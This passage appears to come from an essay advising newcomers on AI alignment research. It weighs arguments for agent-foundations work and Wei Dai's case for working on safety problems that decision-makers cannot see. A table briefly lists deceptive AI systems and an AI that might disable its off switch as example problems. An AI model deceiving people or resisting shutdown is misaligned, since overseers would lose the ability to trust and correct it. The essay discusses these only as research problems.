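| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build an AI system that people understand | Demski, who has argued that it is possible | Good reasoning may be too messy for an exact theory |
| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict roughly what any AI system will do | John Wentworth | The same, for a more demanding goal |

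Precise specification and prediction are easy to confuse. For precise specification, researchers need a theory that lets us satisfactorily understand and predict how at least one advanced AI system will act, and people can then build that system. For prediction, they need a theory that does this for every advanced AI system, including neural networks that nobody designed with the theory in mind. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had argued for prediction, although some critics seemed to think it was MIRI's aim.

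Of the four arguments, the one from incidental utility is the most modest, because its supporters only have to show that the research does some good. Supporters of the other three hold that this research is the most important kind of safety research, and that nobody can align systems smarter than people without it. Dai gave his worry about speeding up AI as a reason for stopping his own work on decision theory.

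Logical induction shows why the disagreement matters to a newcomer. It clearly succeeded as deconfusion. It is only a start towards specifying a real system, because the algorithm is far too slow to use, and it doesn't predict what any existing neural network will do. So one supporter of agent foundations could tell a student with a comparable result that she had succeeded, another that she had only made a start, and a third that she had missed the point.

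A newcomer can partly protect herself by deciding in advance which argument her project is meant to serve. If she is aiming for prediction, she should eventually be able to name a system and say what it will do. If she is aiming for deconfusion, she could write down the question that confuses her and check a year later whether she would now ask a different one. Both checks are slow, but they are better than waiting to find out which standard a reviewer uses.

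### Problems that leaders cannot see

In 2025, Wei Dai made a different case for working on obscure problems. He calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it. He argues that they are unlikely to release an AI system, or allow its release, while a legible problem is obviously unsolved, but may go ahead without noticing more obscure problems. Dai concludes that work on legible problems may do little good, or even do harm, because each solution removes a reason to delay release and leaves less time to solve the obscure ones.

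For example, suppose a safe system requires solving two problems. Leaders understand the first, which will take six years to solve, but don't know about the second, which will take five. They wait six years for the first, and by then researchers have solved both. Now suppose extra effort solves the first problem in four years. Leaders then release the system a year before researchers solve the second. If somebody had explained the second problem to them, they would have waited five years. This is why Dai thinks making an obscure problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

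By "legible", Dai means legible to decision-makers, so this is not a defence of research that newcomers can't follow. Some examples show that a problem can be clear to either group without being clear to the other, though how to classify each one is a matter of judgement.

| | A newcomer can tell what would solve it | A newcomer can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| **A leader can see the danger** | An off switch that the AI has no reason to disable | AI systems that deceive people, since researchers have no agreed definition of deception |
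| **A leader can't see the danger** | The conjecture about natural latents | Logical counterfactuals |

Dai expects researchers and funders to overlook many of the problems that leaders can't see, so a student who picks one will find fewer people able to judge her work. But his argument is no reason to leave such a problem vague. Telling other researchers clearly what would count as solving it would not make leaders release anything sooner, and might be the first step towards explaining the danger to those leaders.

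The main objection is that leaders may release AI systems without waiting for solutions even to problems they understand. Commenters pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". One commenter expected competition to push companies into releasing a system even if they had been shown a 20% chance of catastrophe. If leaders behave this way, solving a problem they understand makes the system safer without bringing its release forward, and explaining an obscure problem to them doesn't delay it.

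Leaders probably fall somewhere in between, and differ from one company to the next, so a student can't use the argument to choose a kind of problem unless she also has a view about the leaders. Dai mentions another objection, drawn from Christiano's defence of early work on training AI with human feedback, that researchers may have to solve some legible problems first to gain the knowledge and skills they need for the obscure ones. Dai would still ask whether there are even less legible problems that are safer and more valuable to work on. Christiano's point has some force for a beginner, though, since she will learn the skills faster on a problem where she can see her mistakes.
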